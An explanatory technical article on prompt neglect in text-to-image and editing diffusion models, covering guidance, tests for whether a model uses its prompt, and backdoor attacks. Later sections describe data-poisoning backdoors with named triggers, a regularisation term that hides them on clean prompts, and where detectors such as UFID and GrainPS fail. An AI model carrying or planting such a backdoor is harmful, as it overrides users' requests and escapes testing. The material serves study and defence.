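# Modality collapse in text-to-image models: how a model comes to ignore its prompt, and regularisation to prevent it

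## What it means for an image model to ignore its prompt

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Many of these models also accept a picture, so a user can upload a photograph and type what should change in it. Researchers call each kind of input or output, such as text or images, a modality. In modality collapse, a model built to use several modalities comes to rely on some and ignore the rest.

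The term "modality collapse" predates today's image generators. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, trace it to early generative models trained on several modalities. They define it for any model that combines inputs, and they test their explanation of it on classifiers, which assign labels rather than generate images. When the ignored input is the text, the failure is prompt neglect, in which changing the prompt has little effect on the picture.

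There is little direct evidence from image generators, and the one study that applies the term "modality collapse" to backdoors in them found that the model relied on the text rather than ignoring it. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted two hidden signals in an image-editing model, one in the text and one in the picture, both intended to make the model output a picture of the attacker's choosing. Nearly all of the effect came from the signal in the text. Even so, once the text contained that signal, the model returned the attacker's picture instead of the one the user wanted.

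### How text gets into the picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that many later studies use. An encoder compresses a training image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$. Training then mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent, with a timestep $t$ setting how much, to give a noisy latent $z_t$. A text encoder $\tau$ turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, roughly one per token (a word or a piece of a word). The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy latent, the timestep and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

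$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

To generate a picture, the software draws pure noise using a number called the seed. It then removes predicted noise step by step, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

This loss rewards the model for using the prompt only where the prompt helps it predict the noise. If a training set paired every caption with the same picture, the best denoiser would ignore captions, because knowing the caption would not improve any prediction. Captions in real training sets carry a lot of information, especially when noise has hidden most of the image, so the model learns to use them. Training on different data can make the text less useful.

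In Stable Diffusion the text reaches the denoiser by cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each patch of the partly generated image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each text token supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The length of these vectors is $d$. The better a patch's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the patch receives. For example, a patch where an animal's head is forming can draw mostly on the token "dog". The softmax makes each patch's weights sum to one, so if one token gets nearly all the weight, the others get little.

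*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, introduced a design that puts text and image tokens into a single sequence and lets each attend to the other. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current state-of-the-art models use it. In this design, the text vectors change from layer to layer along with the image, but the loss still measures only the image.

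*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) studies the effects of that asymmetry by training small classifiers on the text vectors at each layer of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 to distinguish nouns, adjectives, numerals and spatial relations. Accuracy fell with depth, and fell fastest for spatial relations. Feeding early-layer text vectors back into later layers during generation, with no retraining, raised overall scores on GenEval (a benchmark of whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours, counts and positions) by 6.48% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% for FLUX. The paper calls this partial loss of detail prompt forgetting. It occurs in models that otherwise follow their prompts, and is much less severe than prompt neglect.

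A model can also ignore one of its text pathways and still use the prompt. Some recent models receive the prompt twice, through attention and through a single summary vector from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) set the summary vector to zero in a model called HiDream-Fast. On short prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, stayed at 30.3. It dropped to 20.2 when they removed the text encoder that feeds attention. The model was still using the prompt without the summary vector, so a test for prompt neglect has to examine the finished picture rather than a single pathway.

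### Guidance

Almost every diffusion model exaggerates the effect of its prompt on purpose. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition (here, the prompt) with an empty one in a random share of examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

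$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $w$ the strength of guidance. Later papers often write the same thing with a guidance scale $s=1+w$ and the symbol $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the guidance gap, the difference that the prompt makes to the denoiser's prediction. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the model ignores the condition at a scale of 0, makes its ordinary conditional prediction at 1, and above 1 also pushes its prediction away from the unconditional one. A high scale reduces the variety of the images, and Ho and Salimans present the method as trading diversity for the quality of each sample.

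Guidance multiplies the difference between the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt. If that difference is zero for every prompt, the result is the empty-prompt prediction at any guidance scale. If training has only shrunk the difference, a higher scale can hide the damage. For example, a difference that is a tenth of its normal size and in the same direction would need a scale ten times larger to have the same effect on a step. A claim that a model still follows its prompt therefore means little without the guidance scale used in the test.

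### Models that take a picture, and models that also write

An image-editing model takes two inputs, a source picture and an instruction, and can ignore either one. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) built such a model, InstructPix2Pix, from Stable Diffusion and trained it on more than 450,000 generated examples. The language model GPT-3 turned a caption such as "photograph of a girl riding a horse" into the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and a matching new caption. Stable Diffusion then drew the before and after pictures from the two captions.

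The instruction enters by the route that captions used to take. The source picture enters through extra channels in the denoiser's first layer, next to the noisy latent, and the weights on those channels start at zero. At the outset, then, the source picture has no influence at all and training has to create it. Brooks and colleagues blanked only the picture in 5% of training examples, only the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. That lets them guide with two separate scales:

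$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)+s_I\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\right]+s_T\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\right]$$

The bracket after $s_I$ is what the source picture $c_I$ contributes, and the bracket after $s_T$ is what the instruction $c_T$ adds once the picture is known. If the $s_T$ bracket were always zero, the instruction would have no effect on the result. If the $s_I$ bracket were always zero, the source picture would have no effect when the instruction is blank.

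Models normally use their two inputs unevenly, though, so low attention to one of them at a late step is not by itself a sign of collapse. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) measures attention from the output patches to the source picture in FLUX.2 Klein over 50 denoising steps. Attention generally fell as the picture took shape, but the amount depended on the edit, and for some local edits it stayed high to the end. Brightening a photograph requires more information from the original than replacing its background does.

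Unified models produce both text and images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three types. Chameleon and Emu3 convert images into tokens, as is done with text, and predict both one token at a time. Transfusion and BAGEL run text and images through one transformer but use diffusion for the image. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 pass a language model's internal vectors to a separate diffusion model. These types can overlap. In Apple's *MANZANO* (2025), for example, a language model predicts image tokens and a diffusion decoder renders them as pixels.

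For models that generate images token by token, *ReasonUni* (2026) writes generation as a conditional distribution $p_\theta(V\mid T)$ over visual tokens $V$ given text $T$. The model neglects its prompt when $p_\theta(V\mid T)$ is nearly the same for every $T$. Token-by-token models do not predict noise while choosing tokens, so the guidance gap defined above does not carry over directly. A tester would have to compare token probabilities or finished pictures instead.

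### Backdoors, poisoning and regularisation

Poisoning means adding altered examples to training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor but not the only one. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes the early attacks on diffusion models as data poisoning that ties a trigger to a preset output, and lists a later attack that edits a few of the model's weights directly, without using any data.

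In the poisoning case the attacker trains on a mixture. Wang and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is the squared-error noise loss for an editing model and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the poisoned examples. The clean part keeps the model useful to people who never meet the trigger. The poisoned part teaches it to produce the attacker's target whenever the trigger is there.

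Regularisation is a term or rule added to training that limits what the model can learn, beyond fitting the data. The most common form adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss. For example, *CARE* (2026) adds a term that pushes the model's internal representations of different images apart, and pushes less hard when their prompts are similar.

Attackers use regularisation too. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, kept a frozen teacher, an unchanged copy of the clean denoiser $\hat{\epsilon}$, and penalised the trained denoiser for departing from it on ordinary prompts:

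$$L_{\text{Reg}}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The goal was a backdoored model that behaves normally until it receives the trigger. The penalty used for this keeps the model's use of ordinary prompts close to what it was before the backdoor was added, which someone trying to prevent prompt neglect would also want.

### Three failures in one editing service

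Picture a website that runs an editing model. A user uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach and types "make it snow".

Under **prompt neglect**, the instruction no longer affects the picture. "Make it snow", "make it sunset" and "turn the dog into a fox" all give much the same result, perhaps the original photograph unchanged or a picture the model gives everyone. The failure needs no trigger and happens on every request, so anyone who tries two different instructions will notice it.

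The closest documented case that involves no attacker comes from personalised models, which a user fine-tunes on a few photographs so that a new token stands for one particular person or object. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) reports that the new token can dominate a detailed prompt while the rest of the prompt is lost. A follow-up, *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026), uses prompts such as "a sks man sitting on a red chair", where "sks" marks the learned person. It attributes the problem to the token itself, which dominates the prompt's embedding and crowds out neighbouring tokens in cross-attention. This falls short of full neglect because it depends on one word. The earlier paper also distinguishes it from language drift, in which the fine-tuned model loses the ability to draw other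 things it could draw before. Extreme language drift would amount to full prompt neglect.

In a **triggered override**, the model follows instructions unless they contain a trigger word planted by an attacker. A user who types "make it snow" for a beach scene gets snow. If an instruction contains the trigger word, the model returns the attacker's picture, such as a cat, with no beach or snow. Testing ordinary instructions will not reveal the override, because the model follows all of them.

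A backdoor can override a prompt to different degrees. Zhai and colleagues built backdoors that add a small patch to the picture, swap one object for another or impose a style, while the model still follows much of the prompt. With their trigger in place, "a dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" produces a cat sitting in the umbrella. Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that replaces the whole output with a fixed picture. They warn that a backdoored editing service would ignore the user's instruction, but this is an extrapolation, because their clean training examples gave the model a caption instead of an instruction and asked it to return a photograph unchanged. In their experiments, the attacker's picture replaced a copy of the photograph rather than a requested edit.

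Wang and colleagues define **backdoor modality collapse** as the case where every input contains a trigger, but only the triggers in some of the inputs determine whether the backdoor activates, and the others have negligible effect. Suppose an attacker trains a model with two triggers, a word in the instruction and a patch on the photograph. After training, the word makes the model produce the attacker's cat, but the patch does almost nothing, so a user whose photograph carries only the patch still gets the snowy beach they asked for. Each of the patches that Wang and colleagues tested did work when they trained with it alone.

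A single model can show both override and backdoor modality collapse. In the backdoored model, the planted word overrode the request and the patch had no effect. Neither implies prompt neglect, because a model that reacts this strongly to one word is using its text input, and it may well follow every prompt that lacks the word. Whether backdoor training also weakens the model's use of ordinary prompts has to be measured separately. On this result, if the website filtered uploaded photographs for patches, it would detect the ineffective trigger but miss the word that activates the backdoor.

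### Other things called collapse

Prompt neglect is easy to confuse with mode collapse, which *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) defines as a drop in the diversity of a model's outputs relative to its training data. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, sampled repeatedly from SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell with one fixed prompt and got surprisingly little visual variation. Their results contradict Rombach and colleagues' 2021 claim that diffusion models avoid the mode collapse seen in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

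A tester can tell the two failures apart by changing one input at a time. If the prompt stays "make it snow" and ten different seeds give ten nearly identical snowy beaches, the failure is mode collapse. More precisely, it is what *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) calls per-prompt diversity collapse, which the paper distinguishes from a model losing whole categories of image found in its training data. The failure is prompt neglect if the picture stays the same when the tester changes the instruction but keeps the seed.

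Mode collapse can even occur when the prompt has too much influence. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) takes prompts that leave one detail open, such as whether an animal seen from the side faces left or right, and raises the guidance scale from 1 to 12 on the same 512 starting noises. In the five prompts it shows, one of the two options takes a growing share of the pictures. Those five had the largest increases, so they give little indication of the effect's average size. Model collapse is a different problem, which *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) explains as the decay that sets in when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output.

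"Modality collapse" has more than one meaning. Research on retrieval and on language models that accept pictures or sound uses the term much as above, except that these models tend to favour text. *MiMIC* (2026) describes models that neglect visual cues in favour of words. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) argues that the neglected information often survives inside the network but goes unused. Training a model on an emotion task raised the accuracy of a probe for that information by 7.5%, and accuracy on the task by 44.5%.

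In dataset distillation, "modality collapse" means something that has little to do with ignoring an input. The aim of distillation here is to replace a large collection of captioned images with a small synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. *Beyond Modality Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the synthetic images cluster together in the space where a network represents them, that the texts cluster elsewhere, and that the distance between the two clusters widens. In one run, the average similarity between examples of the same modality rose only from 0.512 to 0.522, but the space has so many dimensions that this more than doubled the paper's measure of crowding. The fault is in the synthetic data, so showing that a method spreads those examples out again does not show that it can make an image generator follow its prompt.

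## Testing whether a model still uses its prompt

The simplest test for prompt neglect is to change the prompt, hold everything else fixed, and measure how much the image changes. This requires no access to the model's internals. If the image does change, the tester next compares the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt, and then checks whether each finished image matches its own prompt better than the prompts for other images.

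### Swapping the prompt

For each pair of prompts, the tester generates one picture per prompt, using the same seed and guidance scale. With an editing model, the source photograph also stays the same. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the two pictures' pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares features that a trained network extracts from the pictures and equals 0 for identical pictures.

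A model can generate different pictures from the same prompt and seed if the batch or the type of GPU changes. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, generated pictures from six models with the prompt and seed fixed, once alone and once in a batch with other prompts. Exact reruns gave identical pixels, but in most configurations batching changed every picture. The average change was slight for the diffusion model SDXL at 16-bit precision (an LPIPS of 0.013), but about 0.3 for Emu3.5, which generates images token by token. Someone who ran the original prompts alone and the swapped prompts in a batch could therefore measure a distance of 0.3 even if the model ignored its prompt completely. Changing the type of GPU had an effect of similar size. Generating every picture alone, on one type of GPU at one precision, avoids the problem.

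A distance also needs something to compare it with. The best comparison is the same set of swaps run on the original model before fine-tuning. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) provides a rough yardstick, based on the mean squared difference between the latents of two pictures. Changing one stylistic modifier at the same seed gave a median of about 0.25, while keeping the prompt and changing the seed gave about 1. Swapping the subject should change the picture more than swapping a style word, but how much more will vary by model. Even a model that follows its prompt will not produce two unrelated pictures from the same seed. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that different prompts with the same starting noise often lead to similar layouts and colours.

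The result of a swap test also depends on which words are changed. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed or replaced single words in prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured the change in the picture. Some changes had no effect. When they removed "bed" from a prompt about a woman in a hospital, the model still put her in a bed, because the rest of the prompt implied one. A tester who swapped only such words would wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring its prompt. Kong and colleagues also found that a word could receive attention inside the network without affecting the picture, so attention maps cannot replace the swap test.

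*AtelierEval* (2026) points out that most commercial image models do not let users set the seed. Without a fixed seed, the tester has to generate perhaps twenty pictures for each prompt and check whether pictures from different prompts differ more than pictures from the same prompt.

### Measuring the guidance gap

A tester who has the model's weights can measure the guidance gap directly. Wen and colleagues average its length over the $T$ steps of generation:

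$$d(c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\rVert_2$$

To compare a fine-tuned model with its original, the tester should give both the same noisy latents, for instance by adding noise to one set of photographs. If each model generates its own latents, these diverge after the first step, and the comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of different inputs. The tester should plot the gap between predictions with and without the prompt at each timestep, because an average can hide a loss confined to the early, noisy steps where the layout forms. A gap near zero at every timestep suggests that the model ignores its prompt. The gap is measured before the guidance scale multiplies it, so a high scale cannot mask the loss.

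A large gap is much weaker evidence that the model is using its prompt properly. Wen and colleagues designed the measure to find memorised prompts, the ones that make a model reproduce a training image. They compared 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion v1 with 2,000 others. Using one picture per prompt and only the first denoising step, they found that the memorised prompt had the larger gap in 96% of random pairings with a non-memorised one. A memorised prompt has a strong effect, but it pulls every seed towards the same picture. A backdoor trigger that forces a fixed picture could plausibly produce a large gap too.

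The gap between a model's predictions with a prompt and with an empty one can also be large when the model ignores what the prompt says. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to draw the same beach for every non-empty prompt, but has left its response to an empty prompt unchanged. The gap is then large for every prompt. A related effect appears in models that write captions for images. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) replaced the correct image features with those of other images, or with zeros. In models with one kind of connector between image and text, the zeros raised the loss more than the wrong images did. Blanking an input therefore partly measures how the model reacts to a blank. Computing the difference between the predictions for two real prompts as well, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')\rVert_2$, solves this problem, since that difference would be zero in the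 beach example.

### Matching pictures to prompts

Prompt matching tests whether the picture contains what the prompt describes, which the two earlier tests don't show. It scores each picture against its own prompt and then against prompts shuffled among the pictures. The usual measure is the CLIP score. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which some papers multiply by 100. Different versions of CLIP give different scores, as *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) notes, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

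In this example, someone fine-tunes a model on pictures of dogs on beaches, with captions unrelated to the pictures. The test prompts ask for a dog on a beach, a red car and a bowl of fruit. The numbers are invented, but they start near the 0.313 that *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Stage of fine-tuning | Dog prompt, own picture | Car prompt, own picture | Fruit prompt, own picture | Matched average | Shuffled average | Difference |
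|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Halfway | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| End | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At the start, each picture scores 0.31 against its own prompt and 0.14 against each of the others. Halfway through, dogs have begun to appear in the car and fruit pictures, which now score 0.25 against their own prompts and 0.22 against the dog prompt. By the end, all three pictures show the same dog on the same beach. Each scores 0.31 against the dog prompt and 0.14 against the other two, so the matched and shuffled averages are equal.

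The score for the dog prompt never changed, so a tester who used only prompts close to the fine-tuning data would have seen nothing wrong. The matched average of 0.20 doesn't show by itself whether the model ignores its prompts or just follows difficult ones poorly, but comparing it with the shuffled average does.

Shuffling also corrects for the scorer's bias towards captions that score well whatever the image. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) tested a scorer on a benchmark that measures how often it ranks an image's original caption above altered versions. The scorer did so 85.75% of the time with the correct images, and still did so 48.75% of the time when the images were shuffled.

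A real test needs a few hundred varied prompts, preferably shuffled several times. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, used CLIP to match pictures made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro to the accident reports behind them. The matching worked better than chance, but such prompts are so alike that a picture of one roadworks accident will fit the report of another fairly well. The difference between matched and shuffled scores will therefore be small even for a model that follows every prompt. The test should compare this difference before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompts, to see whether it has shrunk.

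CLIP scores are coarse. When a prompt asks for three dogs, a picture of two may score about as well as a picture of three. Question-based scores check such details one at a time. TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering) turns a prompt into questions about its objects, attributes, counts and relations, has a second model answer them from the picture, and reports the share of correct answers. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports models whose TIFA scores fell while their CLIP scores held up. *BideDPO* (2025) uses a simpler version that asks a vision-language model one yes-or-no question, whether the picture depicts the prompt. Question-based scores need a shuffled baseline too, because the answer to "Is there a person?" is yes for many pictures.

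### What the tests estimate

Behind all three tests is one quantity, the mutual information between prompt and picture. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the picture $X$ that comes from knowing the prompt $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right]$$

This average is zero exactly when the model draws from the same distribution of pictures for every prompt, which means it ignores the prompt completely. For an editing model, the measure is the same average with the source photograph held fixed.

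Kong and colleagues show how to calculate the mutual information between image and prompt from a denoiser. For the best possible denoiser $\hat\epsilon$, $-\log p(x)$ equals half the squared error, summed over all noise levels $\alpha$, plus a constant. The same holds for $-\log p(x\mid y)$ when the denoiser also receives the prompt. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the constant and leaves half the total reduction in error from adding the prompt. The mutual information is the average of this difference over image-prompt pairs.

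One more step turns this into the guidance gap. The best prediction without a prompt is the average of the best predictions with each prompt that could have gone with that noisy image. Averaged over examples, the squared errors then add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle: the error without the prompt equals the error with it plus the squared distance between the two predictions. So

$$I(X;Y)=\frac{1}{2}\int\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)\rVert_2^2\right]d\alpha$$

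This is half the squared guidance gap, summed over noise levels. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) similarly shows that, at any one step, the immediate gain in agreement with the prompt from raising the guidance scale is proportional to the average squared gap.

Wen and colleagues' measure $d$ is only loosely related to the integral, because it averages unsquared lengths over the sampler's own steps. Real networks are also not the best possible denoisers. Kong and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their estimate is an upper or a lower bound, and it can go wrong as in the beach example, where the empty-prompt prediction is not the average of anything.

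Prompt matching tests for mutual information between prompts and images by comparing the scores of generated images paired with their own prompts and with shuffled ones. If the score were $\log p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, its average over matched pairs would be the mutual information, and its average over shuffled pairs would be zero or less. CLIP and TIFA scores are proxies for this log ratio. When the mutual information is zero, no score can separate matched from shuffled pairs except by chance, but a crude score can also fail to separate them when the mutual information is positive.

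The swap test is the least strict of the three. Suppose a new prompt only reshuffles which seed gives which picture, so that seed 7 changes from a dog to a cat and seed 8 from a cat to a dog. Every picture changes, yet the prompt doesn't affect how likely any picture is to appear. A small distance across many well-chosen swaps is therefore good evidence that the model neglects its prompt, but a large distance needs support from prompt matching before it counts as evidence that the model uses it.

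Mutual information measures only how much images depend on their prompts, not whether they match them. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, imagine a model that draws a cat when the prompt asks for a dog, and a dog when it asks for a cat. The prompt completely determines the animal, so the model would pass the swap and gap tests, and only prompt matching would detect the error.

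### Why a good FID proves little

That same cat-and-dog model would have a nearly perfect FID. Fréchet Inception Distance, to give it its full name, is a standard measure of image quality. Software passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and takes 2,048 numbers from each picture. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each set, with means $\mu_r,\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r,\Sigma_g$, and computes the distance between them:

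$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, but the formula doesn't include the prompt. A model that ignored every prompt and produced random, realistic pictures in the same mix as the real ones would score close to zero. *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) reported low FIDs for face generators that ignored the text. FID does detect when a model produces the same picture for every prompt, because the generated set then has almost no spread.

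As a remedy, *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) proposed computing the distance on pictures and their conditions together. A more recent version from Koo and colleagues compares the real and generated pictures given each prompt, so a model scores worse if its pictures do not vary with the prompt. This version had a correlation of 0.97 with human preferences on one benchmark.

People who fine-tune a model on their own photographs tend to measure how similar its output is to those photographs. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) warns that a model that just reproduces the photographs can score very well on this measure while responding poorly to new prompts.

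### Why ordinary prompts miss a trigger

All of these tests can miss a triggered override, because ordinary prompts do not set it off. Even if one prompt in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, and the override cut that picture's CLIP score by 0.17, the average would fall by only 0.000017.

A model can perform well on ordinary inputs and still ignore its prompt on others, as results from models that take a picture and a question and answer in text show. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, fine-tuned two such models, LLaVA and InternVL, on two question-answering datasets. In 10% of the training examples, they added a visual trigger to the picture and replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. On one dataset, LLaVA then answered 90.23% of clean questions correctly and gave the refusal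 to 98.66% of questions whose picture contained the trigger.

With the trigger present, the wording of the question hardly mattered. Rong and colleagues used this to build a detector that in effect swaps the prompt on every request. It keeps the picture, replaces every token of the question with a random one, and compares the two answers. A clean model usually gives a different answer and becomes less certain. The detector flags a request only if the answers share a long enough phrase and the model's uncertainty barely changes. Across eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger type, it cut the attack success rate to 0.30% or less with no meaningful loss of accuracy. In a further test with triggers in both the picture and the text, it cut the rate from 32.02% to 4.46%. Identifying which of the two triggers is responsible requires another method, based on Shapley values.

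Rong and colleagues did not test image generators, and their detector suits the attack they chose, in which one fixed answer replaces the whole output. UFID, an earlier detector for image generators, uses much the same idea. It adds random phrases to a prompt and checks whether the picture stays the same. This works if the trigger takes over the whole picture. If the trigger only turns a cat into a dog, the added phrases still change the picture, so the detector does not flag the prompt.

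In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (IJCAI 2025), Xu, Zhong and colleagues looked for a sign that both kinds of backdoor share, and tested it on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" produce similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers. If "beautiful" is part of a trigger, their keys and values differ greatly. Xu and colleagues call this semantic misalignment.

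GrainPS pairs each word of a prompt with each object word and measures how similar the pair's keys and values are to those of the object word alone. Some pairs without a trigger also differ a lot from the object word ("motorcycle store" and "store", for example), so the method subtracts the similarity that the language model BERT computes for the same pair. GrainPS flags a word as a likely trigger if it scores below a threshold, set using 1,000 clean prompts, with enough object words.

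Xu and colleagues trained six backdoored models for each of four attacks and tested each model on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that had a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged). T2IShield is a detector that checks whether the attention maps for different words have become alike.

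| Attack | What the trigger changes | UFID | T2IShield | GrainPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Whole picture | 74.09 | 87.71 | 96.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 98.36 | 73.67 | 93.09 |
| Personalization | One kind of object | 11.10 | 20.36 | 88.40 |
| EvilEdit | One kind of object | 5.90 | 36.02 | 86.93 |

The improvement on the last two attacks is large, but half of the test prompts contained a trigger, which inflates any detector's precision. Against EvilEdit, GrainPS had a precision of 83.99% and a recall of 90.61%, which implies that it flagged about 17% of clean prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, it would raise roughly 190 false alarms for every trigger it caught. GrainPS also needs the model's weights, and Xu and colleagues did not test it on newer designs such as Stable Diffusion 3.

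## Finding which input activates a backdoor

A detector can flag a request that contains a trigger without showing which input the model is responding to. Attack success rate, the share of outputs that show the attacker's target, doesn't show this either. If an attacker puts one trigger in the text and another in the picture, and the model produces the target, it may have responded to the text alone, the picture alone, or only the combination. A tester who knows both triggers can tell these cases apart by running the model four times on each example: with no trigger, with each trigger alone, and with both.

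Wang and colleagues identified which input activates a backdoor as part of their study of backdoor modality collapse. They presented the study in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Eighteen backdoored models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix on CelebA, a public collection of captioned face photographs, and kept a tenth of the pictures for validation. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained the model to return the face unchanged on clean examples and to output a fixed target picture, such as a cat, on poisoned ones.

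They tried three pairs of triggers, each with an object pasted onto the photograph and text added to the caption: a white box with the invented word "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". They trained on each pair at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, under two protocols.

In OR poisoning, the training set contains three equal groups of poisoned examples. The first group has only the text trigger, the second has only the image trigger, and the third has both. The stated rate applies to each group, so at 10% the poisoned examples make up 30% of the training set. AND poisoning uses a single group, in which every example has both triggers.

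Most of the models trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 16, or 64,000 examples, but OR poisoning at 1% used 8,000 steps. Under OR poisoning at 10%, roughly 6,400 of the 64,000 examples had the image trigger alone and the attacker's target as the correct output, which should be ample for a model to learn from.

### Scoring the four combinations

The score for each run measures whether the output looks more like the attacker's target or like the normal output. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that contain a trigger, and $\mathbf{z}_S$ the CLIP vector of the resulting output. The score compares it with the CLIP vectors of the target picture and of a clean reference output:

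$$v(S)=\cos(\mathbf{z}_S,\mathbf{z}_{\text{target}})-\cos(\mathbf{z}_S,\mathbf{z}_{\text{clean}})$$

Here is an invented example for one photograph:

| Triggers in the input | $v$ |
|---|---|
| None | −0.50 |
| Image only | −0.45 |
| Text only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.46 |

If CLIP gives the face and the cat a similarity of 0.50, a perfect copy of the face scores 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, and a perfect copy of the cat scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. In the example, the text trigger moves the output's score almost all the way from the face's to the cat's, while the image trigger barely changes it.

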